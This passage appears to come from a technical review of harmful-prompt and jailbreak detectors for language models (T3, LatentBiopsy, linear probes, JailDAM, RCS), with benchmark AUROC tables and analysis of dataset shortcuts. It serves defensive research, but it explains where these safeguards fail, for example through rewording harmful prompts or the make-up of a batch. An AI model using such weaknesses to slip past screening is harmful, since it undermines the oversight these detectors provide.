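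The other test used OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that language models tend to refuse by mistake. Ganguly and colleagues used 3,500 of these prompts as the reference set and tested T3 on another 1,500, along with 600 toxic prompts. T3's AUROC was 0.91 with the Gaussian mixture and 0.93 with the one-class SVM, about as good as DuoGuard's 0.93. Because the safe prompts also sounded risky, T3 couldn't succeed just by flagging sensitive subjects. But to build a reference set like this, somebody must first sort borderline prompts into safe and harmful, which is much of the work the approach was meant to avoid.

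T3 did no better than chance on pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a collection in which people chose the better of two answers. With the chosen answers as the safe reference and the rejected ones as harmful, every method had an AUROC of about 0.5. The two answers in a pair often differed very little, and many of the chosen ones contained profanity. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that detectors like T3 work when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions and fail when the regions overlap. For cases near the boundary, they recommend adding a method that reasons about intent.

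### The same prompt can score differently in another batch

T3's recall and coverage features depend on the other prompts in the batch. Suppose k is 5 and a batch contains 31 recipe questions and one question about breaking into somebody's email. The ball around the email question has to reach its fifth-nearest neighbour in the batch, which is a recipe question, so the ball is large. It will also contain many ordinary prompts from the reference set, which makes the email question look typical.

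If all 32 prompts are about breaking into email accounts, each has close neighbours, so the balls are small and may contain no reference prompts. In that case, all 32 prompts look anomalous. The same would happen to 32 harmless prompts about one obscure chess opening.

These two features cannot detect a single strange prompt if the rest of the batch resembles the reference set. With m reference prompts and n prompts in a large batch, its ball will contain about k·m/n reference prompts on average, however strange it is. The other prompts in the batch come from the same distribution as the reference prompts, so a larger ball takes in about the same share of each set.

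Harmful prompts become visible when there are enough of them to be each other's neighbours. Let g(x) be the density of the batch at x. The theoretical analysis by Ganguly and colleagues implies that the expected number of reference prompts inside the ball around x is, for large samples,

N(x) = k · (m/n) · f₀(x) / g(x)

where f₀ is again the density of harmless prompts. If a share π of the batch is harmful, then g = (1 − π)f₀ + πf₁, and the formula becomes

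N(x) = k · (m/n) / (1 − π + π·L(x))

So these features contain the likelihood ratio L, which a one-class detector isn't supposed to have. T3 gets some information about harmful prompts from the batch without labels, and the amount depends on π.

In the previous section's invented example, questions about getting into other people's accounts were 68 times as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones, and everyday questions 0.3 times as common. With k = 5 and equally many reference and batch prompts, the expected numbers are:

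| Harmful share of the batch | Reference prompts near a question about accounts | Reference prompts near an everyday question |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 7.7 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1% | 4.7 | 5.0 |

When half the batch is harmful, the questions are easy to tell apart. At 0.1%, the numbers are nearly the same.

Ganguly and colleagues did not test how the make-up of the batch affects T3. Their conference poster describes the test data as a mixture of safe and harmful prompts. If they scored each collection as one batch, harmful prompts made up 29% of the OR-Bench batch and 16% of the HILL batch, probably far more than in ordinary traffic. The make-up of the batch might also help explain the gap between AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench has more than twice as many requests as HarmBench, and they closely resemble one another, so each would have near neighbours in the batch.

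Ganguly and colleagues measured how much the batch features contribute by testing each pair of features separately on four collections, including offensive posts and harmful prompts in several languages. Precision and density, which don't depend on the batch, gave an AUROC of about 0.95 to 0.97 and missed 21% to 35% of harmful texts at a 5% false positive rate. Recall and coverage, which do depend on it, gave 0.98 to more than 0.99 and missed 0.1% to 4%. Without the batch, T3 would therefore still be a good detector of such text, but it would lose most of its advantage at a low false positive rate. They did not run this comparison on plain harmful requests such as those in HarmBench.

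They also built T3 into vLLM, a program that runs language models for many users at once, and had it check texts in groups of 32. This slowed generation by only 1.5% to 6%. But the experiment measured speed, and a group of 32 texts from ordinary users would rarely contain several similar harmful ones.

### Standard distance methods often rank harm as typical

The Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour distance and the likelihood under a Gaussian mixture score each prompt separately, so they don't have this problem. Ganguly and colleagues tested them on the same collections, along with several methods adapted from image research. The figures below are AUROC values.

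| Collection | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | Gaussian mixture | FDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| HarmBench | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| XSTest | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.80 |

On AdvBench, the Mahalanobis distance usually ranked harmless prompts as more unusual than harmful ones, and at a 5% false positive rate it caught one of the 520 harmful requests. In the main comparison of nine standard methods on six collections, 41 of the 54 AUROC values are below 0.5.

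FDBD is the only one of the nine detectors whose AUROC stayed above 0.5 on all six collections. It measures how far a prompt lies from a classifier's decision boundary. No suitable classifier existed for this task, so Ganguly and colleagues trained one to distinguish safe texts from artificial background texts. FDBD's score is therefore not simply a distance from safe prompts. It also doesn't reliably rank harmful text as unusual. Outside those six collections, its AUROC fell to 0.35 on one collection of toxic text and to 0.42 on OR-Bench.

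The previous section's model can't explain values this low. There, harmful prompts were shifted along one axis and otherwise varied as much as harmless ones, which gave the distance an AUROC of 0.60. Suppose harmful prompts also have 5% less variance along the other 999 axes, perhaps because they are all short commands while the harmless prompts include long conversations and computer code. The average squared distance of harmful prompts then drops from 1,016 to 966, below the harmless average of 1,000, because the lower variance subtracts more than the shift adds. The AUROC falls to about 0.29.

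Reversing the Mahalanobis distance score would raise its AUROC on AdvBench to 0.73. But it would lower the AUROC on the six collections of toxic text from between 0.62 and 0.73 to between 0.27 and 0.38, so neither direction works for both kinds of harm.

The reference set may partly explain the low values. In the main text, Ganguly and colleagues list Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant as the sources of safe prompts. In the appendix, they add hh-rlhf as a fourth source of equal size, and elsewhere they say that even its "safe" examples contain a lot of toxic content. If a quarter of the reference set came from hh-rlhf, some harmful requests may look typical because the set contains similar text.

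Their other experiments show that plain harmful requests don't always look more typical than harmless ones, and that the result depends on what the reference set contains. With Alpaca alone as the reference, the Mahalanobis distance separated toxic from safe text with the AUROC of 0.944 reported in the first section, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 with the mixed reference. On OR-Bench, where the reference set consisted of safe prompts that sound risky, the Gaussian mixture had an AUROC of 0.75.

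### LatentBiopsy measures a single angle

A simpler detector appeared in March 2026 and seemed to do much better on plain requests. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, introduced LatentBiopsy, which needs only 200 safe prompts and no sentence encoders. It reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token in the language model itself. From the 200 hidden states, it computes the first principal component c, which is the direction along which they vary most. For a new prompt with hidden state h, it then calculates the angle

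θ = arccos( h·c / ‖h‖ )

The angle ignores the length of h, which tends to grow from layer to layer. LatentBiopsy fits a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ to the angles of the 200 safe prompts. Its anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the new angle's density, which ranks prompts by

|θ − μ₀| / σ₀

An angle that is unusually small therefore counts as much as one that is unusually large.

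Llorente-Saguer tested LatentBiopsy on three versions each of two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B: one without safety training, one trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" one without the internal direction that produces refusals. The harmful prompts were the 520 from AdvBench. LatentBiopsy separated them from 520 ordinary Alpaca instructions with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964, and from the 250 harmless XSTest prompts with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six versions.

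Removing the refusal direction barely changed LatentBiopsy's AUROC, which stayed within 0.005 of its value on the version trained to follow instructions. LatentBiopsy therefore detects something other than the part of the model that triggers refusals.

The angles of the two models without safety training look like this, with standard deviations where Llorente-Saguer reports them:

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Harmless prompts with alarming words | Harmful prompts |
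|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 67° ± 16° | 63° | 104° ± 2° |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 104° ± 11° | 104° | 78° ± 2° |

Harmful prompts have larger angles than ordinary ones in one model and smaller angles in the other. LatentBiopsy handles both cases because it measures deviation in either direction, whereas a fixed rule such as "large angles are dangerous" would have failed in one of the models. Llorente-Saguer has no explanation for the difference.

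The harmful angles are also similar, with a standard deviation of about 2°. This can make a high AUROC misleading. If the ordinary angles in Qwen3.5-0.8B were exactly Gaussian, a 1% false positive rate would require an upper threshold of about 107°. Harmful prompts average 104°, so only about 7% of them would exceed that threshold. At a 5% false positive rate, the threshold would be about 97°, and the detector would catch nearly all harmful prompts.

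Real angles don't follow a Gaussian exactly, and the reported results suggest more false alarms than the Gaussian estimate. The precision at 90% recall implies that LatentBiopsy flagged between 7% and 13% of ordinary Alpaca instructions when it caught 90% of AdvBench.

Adding more principal components lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. This fits the earlier calculation, in which each extra axis added ordinary variation to the score.

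Llorente-Saguer acknowledges that the test was limited to two models from the same developer, with AdvBench as the only source of harmful prompts and Alpaca as the only source of ordinary ones. He suggests that the harmful angles most likely fall in a narrow range because AdvBench requests share a sentence pattern, which makes their hidden states at the last token almost identical. Nobody had tested whether an attacker could word a harmful prompt so that its angle looks ordinary.

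Llorente-Saguer also used harmful examples indirectly, by choosing the layer with the highest AUROC on the same prompts he used to report his results. He argues that this made little difference, because every layer scored above 0.88 and the best exceeded the worst by less than 0.08.

### A broader test found much lower scores

A month later, Llorente-Saguer (2026) addressed several of these limits in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. He tested 12 models from four families and added HarmBench and JailbreakBench to the harmful prompts. He chose layers using a separate set of examples and removed the punctuation at the end of every prompt, because AdvBench requests end in a full stop and Alpaca instructions usually don't.

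One of the detectors in this test, which was closely related to LatentBiopsy, measured the angle between a prompt's vector and the mean vector of 100 safe prompts. Others used the first principal component of the safe prompts or the prompt's perplexity. None of these scores reached an AUROC of 0.78 on any of the 12 models, and all had a recall below 5% at a 1% false positive rate. Even these AUROC values are inflated for scores where either a high or a low value could indicate harm, because Llorente-Saguer used the labelled test prompts to reverse any score whose AUROC was below 0.5.

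Unlike LatentBiopsy, the test used max pooling over all the tokens instead of the last token's hidden state, and it measured angles from the mean of the safe prompts instead of their first principal component. It also used the layers that worked best for a supervised direction, and those layers may not suit an anomaly score. These changes could account for part of the drop, so the results don't show how LatentBiopsy itself would do on HarmBench.

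The models' hidden states did contain information about harm that the safe-only scores missed. On the same prompts, a direction fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught about 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. The simplest supervised direction runs from the mean of the harmless examples to the mean of the harmful ones. It lay at an average angle of 82° to the first principal component of the harmless prompts, which is the axis along which they vary most. A prompt could therefore move a long way towards the harmful examples while hardly moving along that axis.

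## How much of a high test score comes from telling datasets apart?

Most of the tests in the previous section used harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. Different teams built these datasets for different purposes, so the prompts also differ in length, punctuation, tone and sentence pattern. Any of these differences can become a dataset shortcut, a feature that lets a detector predict a prompt's label by recognizing which dataset it came from, without assessing whether it is harmful.

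The final punctuation that Llorente-Saguer removed separates AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly. He attributes the full stops to AdvBench, but *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows an AdvBench request without one. Whichever dataset has them, a detector could score highly by checking only the last character of each prompt.

We can estimate how much this could help a distance score by using the earlier model, in which each prompt is a vector of 1,000 independent numbers. Suppose we replace one of the numbers with a yes-or-no entry for whether the prompt ends in a full stop, as 1% of harmless prompts and all harmful prompts do. This entry has a standard deviation of about 0.1 among harmless prompts, so a prompt that ends in a full stop lies about 10 standard deviations from the mean along that axis, which adds 99 to D². The Mahalanobis distance would then have an AUROC of about 0.94,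 even if the harmful prompts were otherwise like the harmless ones. A supervised probe would do better still, because it would learn to give that entry a large weight.

Ganguly and colleagues tested detectors on data that contained no harmful text. The reference set consisted of mathematics problems, and the anomalies were texts about subjects such as philosophy or cooking. Nearly all the methods did extremely well, often with an almost perfect AUROC. This is useful for keeping a mathematics tutor on its subject, but it means that a detector can get a top score by flagging harmless text such as recipes.

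### Testing on a dataset the detector has never seen

Researchers usually test a classifier by cross-validation. They shuffle the examples, train on four fifths, test on the remaining fifth, and rotate until every example has been tested once. If the examples come from several datasets, each dataset appears in both the training and test sets, so shortcuts learned in training still work in the test.

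Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which means training a detector on all datasets except one and testing it on that one. He collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that a model processes for its user. His detector was a linear probe on one token's hidden state. The table shows its AUROC on four models.

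| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. The official test sets that come with some of the datasets did not show this increase. AUROC on them was 0.997, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts.

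Some of the drop may come from how the overall AUROC is calculated. It compares scores from all the held-out datasets as if they shared one scale, but a different probe scores each dataset. The scales probably differ, because the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Different scales can't explain the whole drop, though. When a dataset contains both malicious and harmless samples, a single probe produces all its scores, and AUROC on these datasets still ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655.

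Probes can also wrongly flag more harmless text when it comes from a dataset they weren't trained on. One of the datasets consists of emails from the company Enron. A probe trained partly on Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of new ones, while a probe trained without them flagged 17.4%.

Among plain harmful requests, the probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out of training. These figures depend on details such as which token the probe reads. When it instead read the last token of the formatted prompt, a few positions later, recall rose to 65% on HarmBench but fell from 71% to 29% on a collection of emails with hidden instructions.

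In this collection, six datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising one of them is enough to determine the label. The problem also occurs in mixed datasets. On five of these, accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower on average under leave-one-dataset-out testing.

Fomin also tested a distance score, which classifies a prompt as harmful or harmless by whether its Mahalanobis distance to the centre of the harmful examples or the harmless ones is smaller. It caught 94.4% of the prompts in AdvBench but 38.2% of those in HarmBench, so its results depend on the dataset at least as much as the probe's do. This method isn't a one-class detector, because it uses harmful examples.

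### Removing the shortcuts did not close the gap

To test whether hidden states reveal which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, Fomin trained a second classifier to predict the dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same hidden states as the probe, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder. Random guessing would be right about 5.6% of the time. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list of mostly zero features, each meant to represent one concept.

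This proves that the shortcuts are available, but a probe might ignore them. Fomin therefore checked how much the probe's weights depend on individual datasets. If w is a feature's weight in a probe trained on everything, and w₍₋ᵢ₎ is its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is

r = minᵢ ( w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe but only 0.1 when one jailbreak collection is left out. Its retention is then 0.05, so nearly all its weight came from that collection. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. By this measure, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% in Gemma-3-27B.

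The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with one of 0.7. A feature can also have low retention without merely identifying a dataset. One dataset, Mosscap, contains almost all the password-extraction attempts and accounts for six of Llama's 14 shortcuts. A feature that correctly recognises such attempts would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, because the probe would have few other examples to learn from.

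When Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features, the average AUROC on mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. The remaining features apparently carried much of the same information, so he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

He also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, or training against a classifier that predicts the dataset. The best remedy raised the score by 0.7 percentage points. The most direct one, deleting the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identify the dataset, did worst and lowered it by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify the dataset seem to carry some of the information about attacks as well. This is plausible because datasets differ in the content of their requests as well as the wording.

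### Harmless prompts in harmful wording

Fomin's test changes everything about the prompts at once, so it can't show what a probe responds to. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) try to change one thing at a time.

In their first experiment, they trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, then tested them on unseen datasets, the harmless Dolly and the harmful HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes for Llama-3.1-8B labelled correctly.

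| Harmful training data | New prompts from the training datasets | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

The worst case among their seven models was Gemma-3-27B trained with ForbiddenQuestions, which caught none of HarmBench and 1.2% of AdvBench.

The probes must have learned something more complicated than "questions are harmful, commands are harmless". That rule could explain their misses on HarmBench and AdvBench, which consist mostly of commands, as Alpaca does, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe using the rule would miss nearly all of HarmBench and AdvBench, but it would also flag the many questions in Dolly, and the probes classified most of Dolly as harmless.

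Llorente-Saguer's results look like a contradiction. His supervised direction, fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca, worked well on test prompts that included HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Several differences could account for this:

- He trained on AdvBench, whose commands resemble those in HarmBench.
- His test prompts also included further requests from AdvBench itself.
- He removed final punctuation and pooled over all tokens.
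- A probe can have a high AUROC and still place its threshold so high that it misses most harmful prompts.

Wang and colleagues also trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. These classifiers nearly matched the probes, with accuracy between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. The test prompts in this comparison came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The result shows that word counts are enough to do well on such a test, but a probe could get the same score by other means.

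In more informative experiments, they asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten ones as harmful, depending on the model and dataset.

GPT-4o then rewrote the same harmless content in different sentence patterns. For AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes now flagged between 0% and 17% of the rewritten prompts. The content was harmless both times, so the change in wording must explain the difference.

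| Version of AdvBench | Share flagged, Gemma-3-4B | Share flagged, Llama-3.1-8B | Share flagged, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless words, original sentence pattern | 76% | 79% | 74% |
| Harmless words, new sentence pattern | 17% | 4% | 0.2% |

Individual words matter as well. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts with alarming words.

I trust the first rewriting result more than the second. An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's instructions, so GPT-4o's paraphrases may resemble Alpaca in style, and the probes may have classified them as harmless for that reason. The rewriting experiments show that familiar wording can make harmless prompts look harmful, but they didn't test harmful content in a new sentence pattern, so they don't measure how often new wording hides a harmful prompt.

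Wang and colleagues argue that the language models themselves understand harm, because the models were right at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether each prompt was harmful. But this test used only the original datasets, so a model that relied on wording could also have passed it. The rewritten prompts would have been a better check.

An informal experiment posted on a forum suggests the same thing. It measured where 20 sets of four sentences fell along a direction in the hidden states that separates refusals from expressions of agreement. Each set contained a command and a statement about something harmful, and a command and a statement about something harmless. Whether a sentence was a command or a statement explained about 64% of the variation left after accounting for the other factors, and whether it was harmful explained about 8%. This is weak evidence about harm probes,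 since the direction came from refusals and the sample was small. Turning a command into a statement also changes more of the sentence than swapping "bomb" for "candle", so we'd expect it to have a larger effect.

### Does AdvBench's narrow cluster come from its wording?

The same question arises for LatentBiopsy, because Llorente-Saguer attributes the narrow range of AdvBench's angles to a shared sentence pattern. Why the angles vary so little is a separate question from why they differ from those of ordinary prompts.

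The AdvBench requests could have similar angles even if they differ a great deal from one another. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, the angles between random vectors and any fixed axis have a standard deviation of about 1.8°, because the vectors can differ in so many other directions. The AdvBench angles in the model with 1,024 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1.7° to 1.9°. Ordinary prompts vary much more, but LatentBiopsy chooses the axis along which they vary most, so almost any other group would seem to vary little in comparison.

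This leaves the difference in the average angle, which is 104° for AdvBench and 67° for ordinary prompts in the same model. Some evidence suggests that wording is responsible:

- LatentBiopsy separated AdvBench from XSTest's harmless prompts perfectly at every layer of this model, including the first. At that point, the model has had little opportunity to work out what a request means. But AdvBench consists of commands and XSTest largely of questions, which is easy to detect from the last few tokens.
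- Wang and colleagues plotted hidden states along their two main axes of variation, and the harmless rewrites fell in the same region as the harmful originals.
- Detectors fitted only on safe prompts did much worse in Llorente-Saguer's later test, without final punctuation, although the other changes he made may also have contributed.

Other evidence suggests that differences in wording don't fully explain the high scores. Llorente-Saguer's supervised direction worked well without the punctuation and carried over to other harmful datasets. Those datasets also contain many commands, but so does Alpaca, so the direction can't be detecting commands alone. In Llorente-Saguer's models, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts lay almost at right angles to the main axis of variation, so a plot of two axes can easily miss it.

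I think wording probably explains much of LatentBiopsy's high score, but the existing comparisons can't settle this because AdvBench has no harmless prompts of its own. The rewrites by Wang and colleagues could supply them. If "How to make a bread" and similar commands also have angles near 104°, LatentBiopsy is responding to wording, whereas angles spread out around 67° would mean it is responding to something closer to harm.

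### Pairs that differ only in harm

A more general test uses pairs of prompts with the same form and subject, where only one is harmful, as in the earlier questions about email accounts. Length, punctuation and tone are little help in telling such prompts apart. XSTest offers these contrasts, and SGXSTest applies the same idea to prompts about Singapore.

Pairs can't tell us how often a detector would flag harmless prompts of an unfamiliar kind, as the probe did with the Enron emails. The test therefore also needs harmless prompts from sources that are absent from the training data or the reference set. Together with rewritten harmful prompts, these would separate the possible explanations:

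| Test prompts | A detector that responds to harm | A detector that responds to familiar harmful wording | A detector that responds to unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts worded like harmful ones | Passes them | Flags them | Depends on the reference set |
| Harmful prompts worded like ordinary ones | Flags them | Passes them | Passes them |
| Harmless prompts from a new source | Passes them | Usually passes them | Flags them |

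It also matters how researchers score the pairs. The obvious method is to count how often the harmful prompt scores higher than its own partner, but this can make a useless detector look excellent. In the model with 1,000 numbers, suppose that the two prompts in a pair are identical except that the harmful one's first number is higher by 4. If x is the harmless prompt's first number, the difference between their squared distances is

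(x + 4)² − x² = 8x + 16

This is positive whenever x is above −2, so the harmful prompt is further from the mean in about 98% of pairs. But the same distance catches only 2.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. Comparing the two prompts in a pair cancels out the other 999 numbers. An operator who receives one prompt has no partner to compare it with, so a fair test has to use one threshold for all prompts.

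The results for T3 and LatentBiopsy described so far don't include such a test on prompts, because both compared XSTest prompts with prompts from other datasets. The closest result is T3's AUROC of about 0.5 on pairs of answers, rather than prompts, from hh-rlhf. Ganguly and colleagues report that the vectors of the two answers in a pair had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. But some rejected answers may have been harmless and some preferred ones harmful, in which case even a perfect harm detector would have scored poorly.

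## Why do harmless prompts look strange, and does comparison with harmful examples help?

A reference set contains only a sample of what people type. If it consists mostly of short English questions, a harmless prompt can lie far from it because of its language, format, subject or length.

| Kind of harmless prompt | What can make it look unusual |
|---|---|
| Text in a rare language | The software that splits text into tokens learns mostly from common languages, so it breaks other words into many short fragments. Hidden states also reflect the language itself. |
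| Computer code | Brackets, indentation and variable names are rare in conversation. The last token may be a bracket instead of a question mark. |
| Pasted logs | Times, addresses and serial numbers are nearly impossible to predict, and hundreds of similar lines may come before the request. |
| Specialist documents | Technical terms move the vector along axes on which everyday prompts barely vary. |
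| Fiction | Narration and dialogue may contain no question or instruction at all. |
| Misspelled text | A typo turns a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments. |

These features affect some scores more than others. A typo can raise perplexity sharply, as it did in "This film is goodd", while the last token's hidden state may hardly change if the model recovers the intended word. A fluent short story may have low perplexity but still lie far from a reference set of questions.

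Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, measured how similar texts of different lengths were to a set of short reference texts. Each text consisted of a passage, a question about it and a correct answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the average vector of new short texts had a cosine similarity of 0.84 to the average of the reference texts. The similarity was 0.18 for texts of 257 to 1,000 tokens and 0.26 for longer ones. Length may not be the only cause, because the short reference texts all came from a single collection, and the other five collections include medical and financial texts. Length alone also wouldn't explain why the longest texts were closer to the reference than the medium ones.

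Adding unusual harmless prompts to the reference set can reduce false positives, but only for kinds of prompt that the operator has thought of. In the earlier model with 1,000 numbers per prompt, Welsh prompts lay 20 standard deviations from the mean along one axis, and the Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all of them. If 2% of the reference prompts were in Welsh, the variance along that axis would rise from 1 to about 8.8. A Welsh prompt's position on that axis would then add about 44 to D² instead of 400, and the distance would flag about 7% of Welsh prompts at an overall false positive rate of 1%.

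### Network security had the same problem

Security researchers tried anomaly detection on computer networks long before anyone screened prompts. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) describes the usual approach, in which a system learns a profile of normal activity from harmless traffic and looks for deviations. Researchers had studied such systems extensively, but network operators rarely used them. The "closed world" of the title is the assumption that the examples of normal activity are complete, so anything else must be an attack. On a real network, harmless events such as a new program or a backup at an unusual hour also deviate from the profile.

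Attacks are also rare, so most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose a network handles 10 million connections a day, and 100 of them are attacks. A detector that catches all 100 and flags 0.1% of the harmless connections raises about 10,100 alarms, of which 99% are false. Someone has to investigate each alarm, knowing only that the connection was unusual.

### JailDAM and the medical questions

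JailDAM, a detector that Nian and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the same weakness, although it screens inputs to models that accept images as well as text. A separate encoder turns each input into a vector. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, then compresses the vector into fewer numbers and tries to reconstruct it. Because the autoencoder trains only on harmless inputs, it should reconstruct similar inputs well and others badly, so JailDAM uses the reconstruction error as its anomaly score.

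*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports several tests of JailDAM and introduces an alternative, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS). The RCS team first tried simpler detectors on JailDAM's own test. They used 414 harmless inputs from MM-Vet, a collection of questions about general images, as the reference set, then tested how well the detectors could tell the remaining fifth of MM-Vet from three collections of attacks.

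| Detector | AUROC on JailDAM's test |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, hidden states of the model LLaVA | 0.994 |
| Mahalanobis distance, separate encoder | 0.977 |
| Nearest neighbours, hidden states of LLaVA | 0.964 |
| JailDAM | 0.955 |
| Nearest neighbours, separate encoder | 0.887 |
| LLaVaGuard, a guard model | 0.755 |

The Mahalanobis distance almost perfectly separated the attacks from the harmless inputs without using any harmful examples. But all the harmless inputs came from MM-Vet, so a detector could separate them just by recognising MM-Vet.

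In a second test, the RCS team trained JailDAM on MM-Vet and tested it on new MM-Vet inputs and a single collection of harmful inputs. The AUROC was 0.913. Without retraining JailDAM, they added harmless inputs from two new sources: medical image questions from VQA-RAD and text instructions from Alpaca. The AUROC fell to 0.706. Recall stayed near 95%, but precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, fell from 95% to 57%. Precision would fall somewhat for any imperfect detector when a test adds more harmless inputs, so the drop in AUROC is better evidence that JailDAM separated harmful from harmless inputs less well after the new sources were added.

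The medical questions caused most of the trouble:

| Inputs | Average reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Harmless, from MM-Vet | 0.099 |
| Harmful | 0.158 |
| Harmless medical questions | 0.166 |

On average, JailDAM reconstructed harmless medical questions slightly less accurately than harmful inputs. The Alpaca instructions were also new but had lower reconstruction errors than the medical questions, so novelty doesn't always produce a high score.

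The AUROC for the medical questions alone was probably well below 0.706. When a test has several harmless sources, the overall AUROC is the average of each source's AUROC, weighted by its number of inputs. MM-Vet's AUROC was 0.913 and Alpaca's errors were low, so the medical questions must have pulled the average down, perhaps with an AUROC below 0.5.

### Subtracting the distance to harmful examples

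A medical question differs from both the harmless prompts in MM-Vet and jailbreaks. A contrastive score accounts for both differences by subtracting an input's distance to harmful examples from its distance to harmless ones, so a high score indicates harm.

RCS has two versions. The Mahalanobis version treats every dataset as a separate Gaussian cloud with its own mean and covariance matrix, and uses the nearest cloud of each kind:

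s_M(z) = min D(z, harmless dataset) − min D(z, harmful dataset)

The nearest-neighbour version subtracts one k-th-nearest-neighbour distance from another, with k = 50:

s_N(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎ harmless‖ − ‖z − z₍ₖ₎ harmful‖

Some invented distances show the effect:

| Prompt | Distance to harmless examples | Distance to harmful examples | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday question | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
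| Harmless medical question | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Plain harmful request | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

By distance to harmless examples alone, the medical question is the most suspicious of the three. The contrastive score puts the harmful request first.

The RCS team justify the subtraction as an approximation of the likelihood ratio, which gives the best possible test. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is −D²/2 plus a constant. If harmless and harmful prompts each form one Gaussian cloud, and both clouds have the same covariance matrix, then

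log L(x) = ½ [ D_harmless(x)² − D_harmful(x)² ]

In the model with 1,000 numbers, this equals 4x₁ − 8, the best test from the earlier calculation. The other 999 numbers, including the one that reflects language, add the same amount to both squared distances, so they cancel in the subtraction. As a result, recall rises from 2.5% to 95% at a 1% false positive rate, and Welsh prompts trigger no more false alarms than English ones.

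RCS subtracts the distances instead of their squares, so it ranks prompts slightly differently from the Gaussian formula. Distances of 12 and 10 differ by 2, as do distances of 42 and 40, but the Gaussian formula gives log likelihood ratios of 22 and 82. The plain difference may be safer for very strange prompts, because the Gaussian formula can give an extreme score to a prompt that resembles neither group.

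The cancellation also requires harmless and harmful examples to vary by similar amounts along axes unrelated to harm. Suppose the harmful examples come in several languages and the harmless ones are nearly all in English, so their standard deviations along the language axis are 2 and 1. A Welsh prompt 20 units from both means on that axis is 20 standard deviations from the harmless mean but only 10 from the harmful mean. This adds 400 to its squared distance from the harmless mean but only 100 to its squared distance from the harmful mean, so the prompt looks strongly harmful. To prevent this, an operator needs harmless and harmful examples that match in features such as language, length and format.

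### Results on new sources and new attacks

The RCS team's main test used a more varied collection. The training set had 1,000 harmless inputs and 1,000 harmful ones. The harmful inputs came from AdvBench, human-written jailbreaks and two families of attack in the JailbreakV-28K collection. Almost all the test inputs came from other sources, and those from JailbreakV-28K belonged to a third family of attack. Two of the test sources, XSTest and FigTxt, supplied both harmless and harmful inputs, so recognising either source wouldn't show whether an input was harmful.

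They also made JailDAM contrastive by training a second autoencoder on harmful inputs and subtracting its reconstruction error from the first one's. The RCS figures in the table are averages over 20 training runs with layer 16 of LLaVA.

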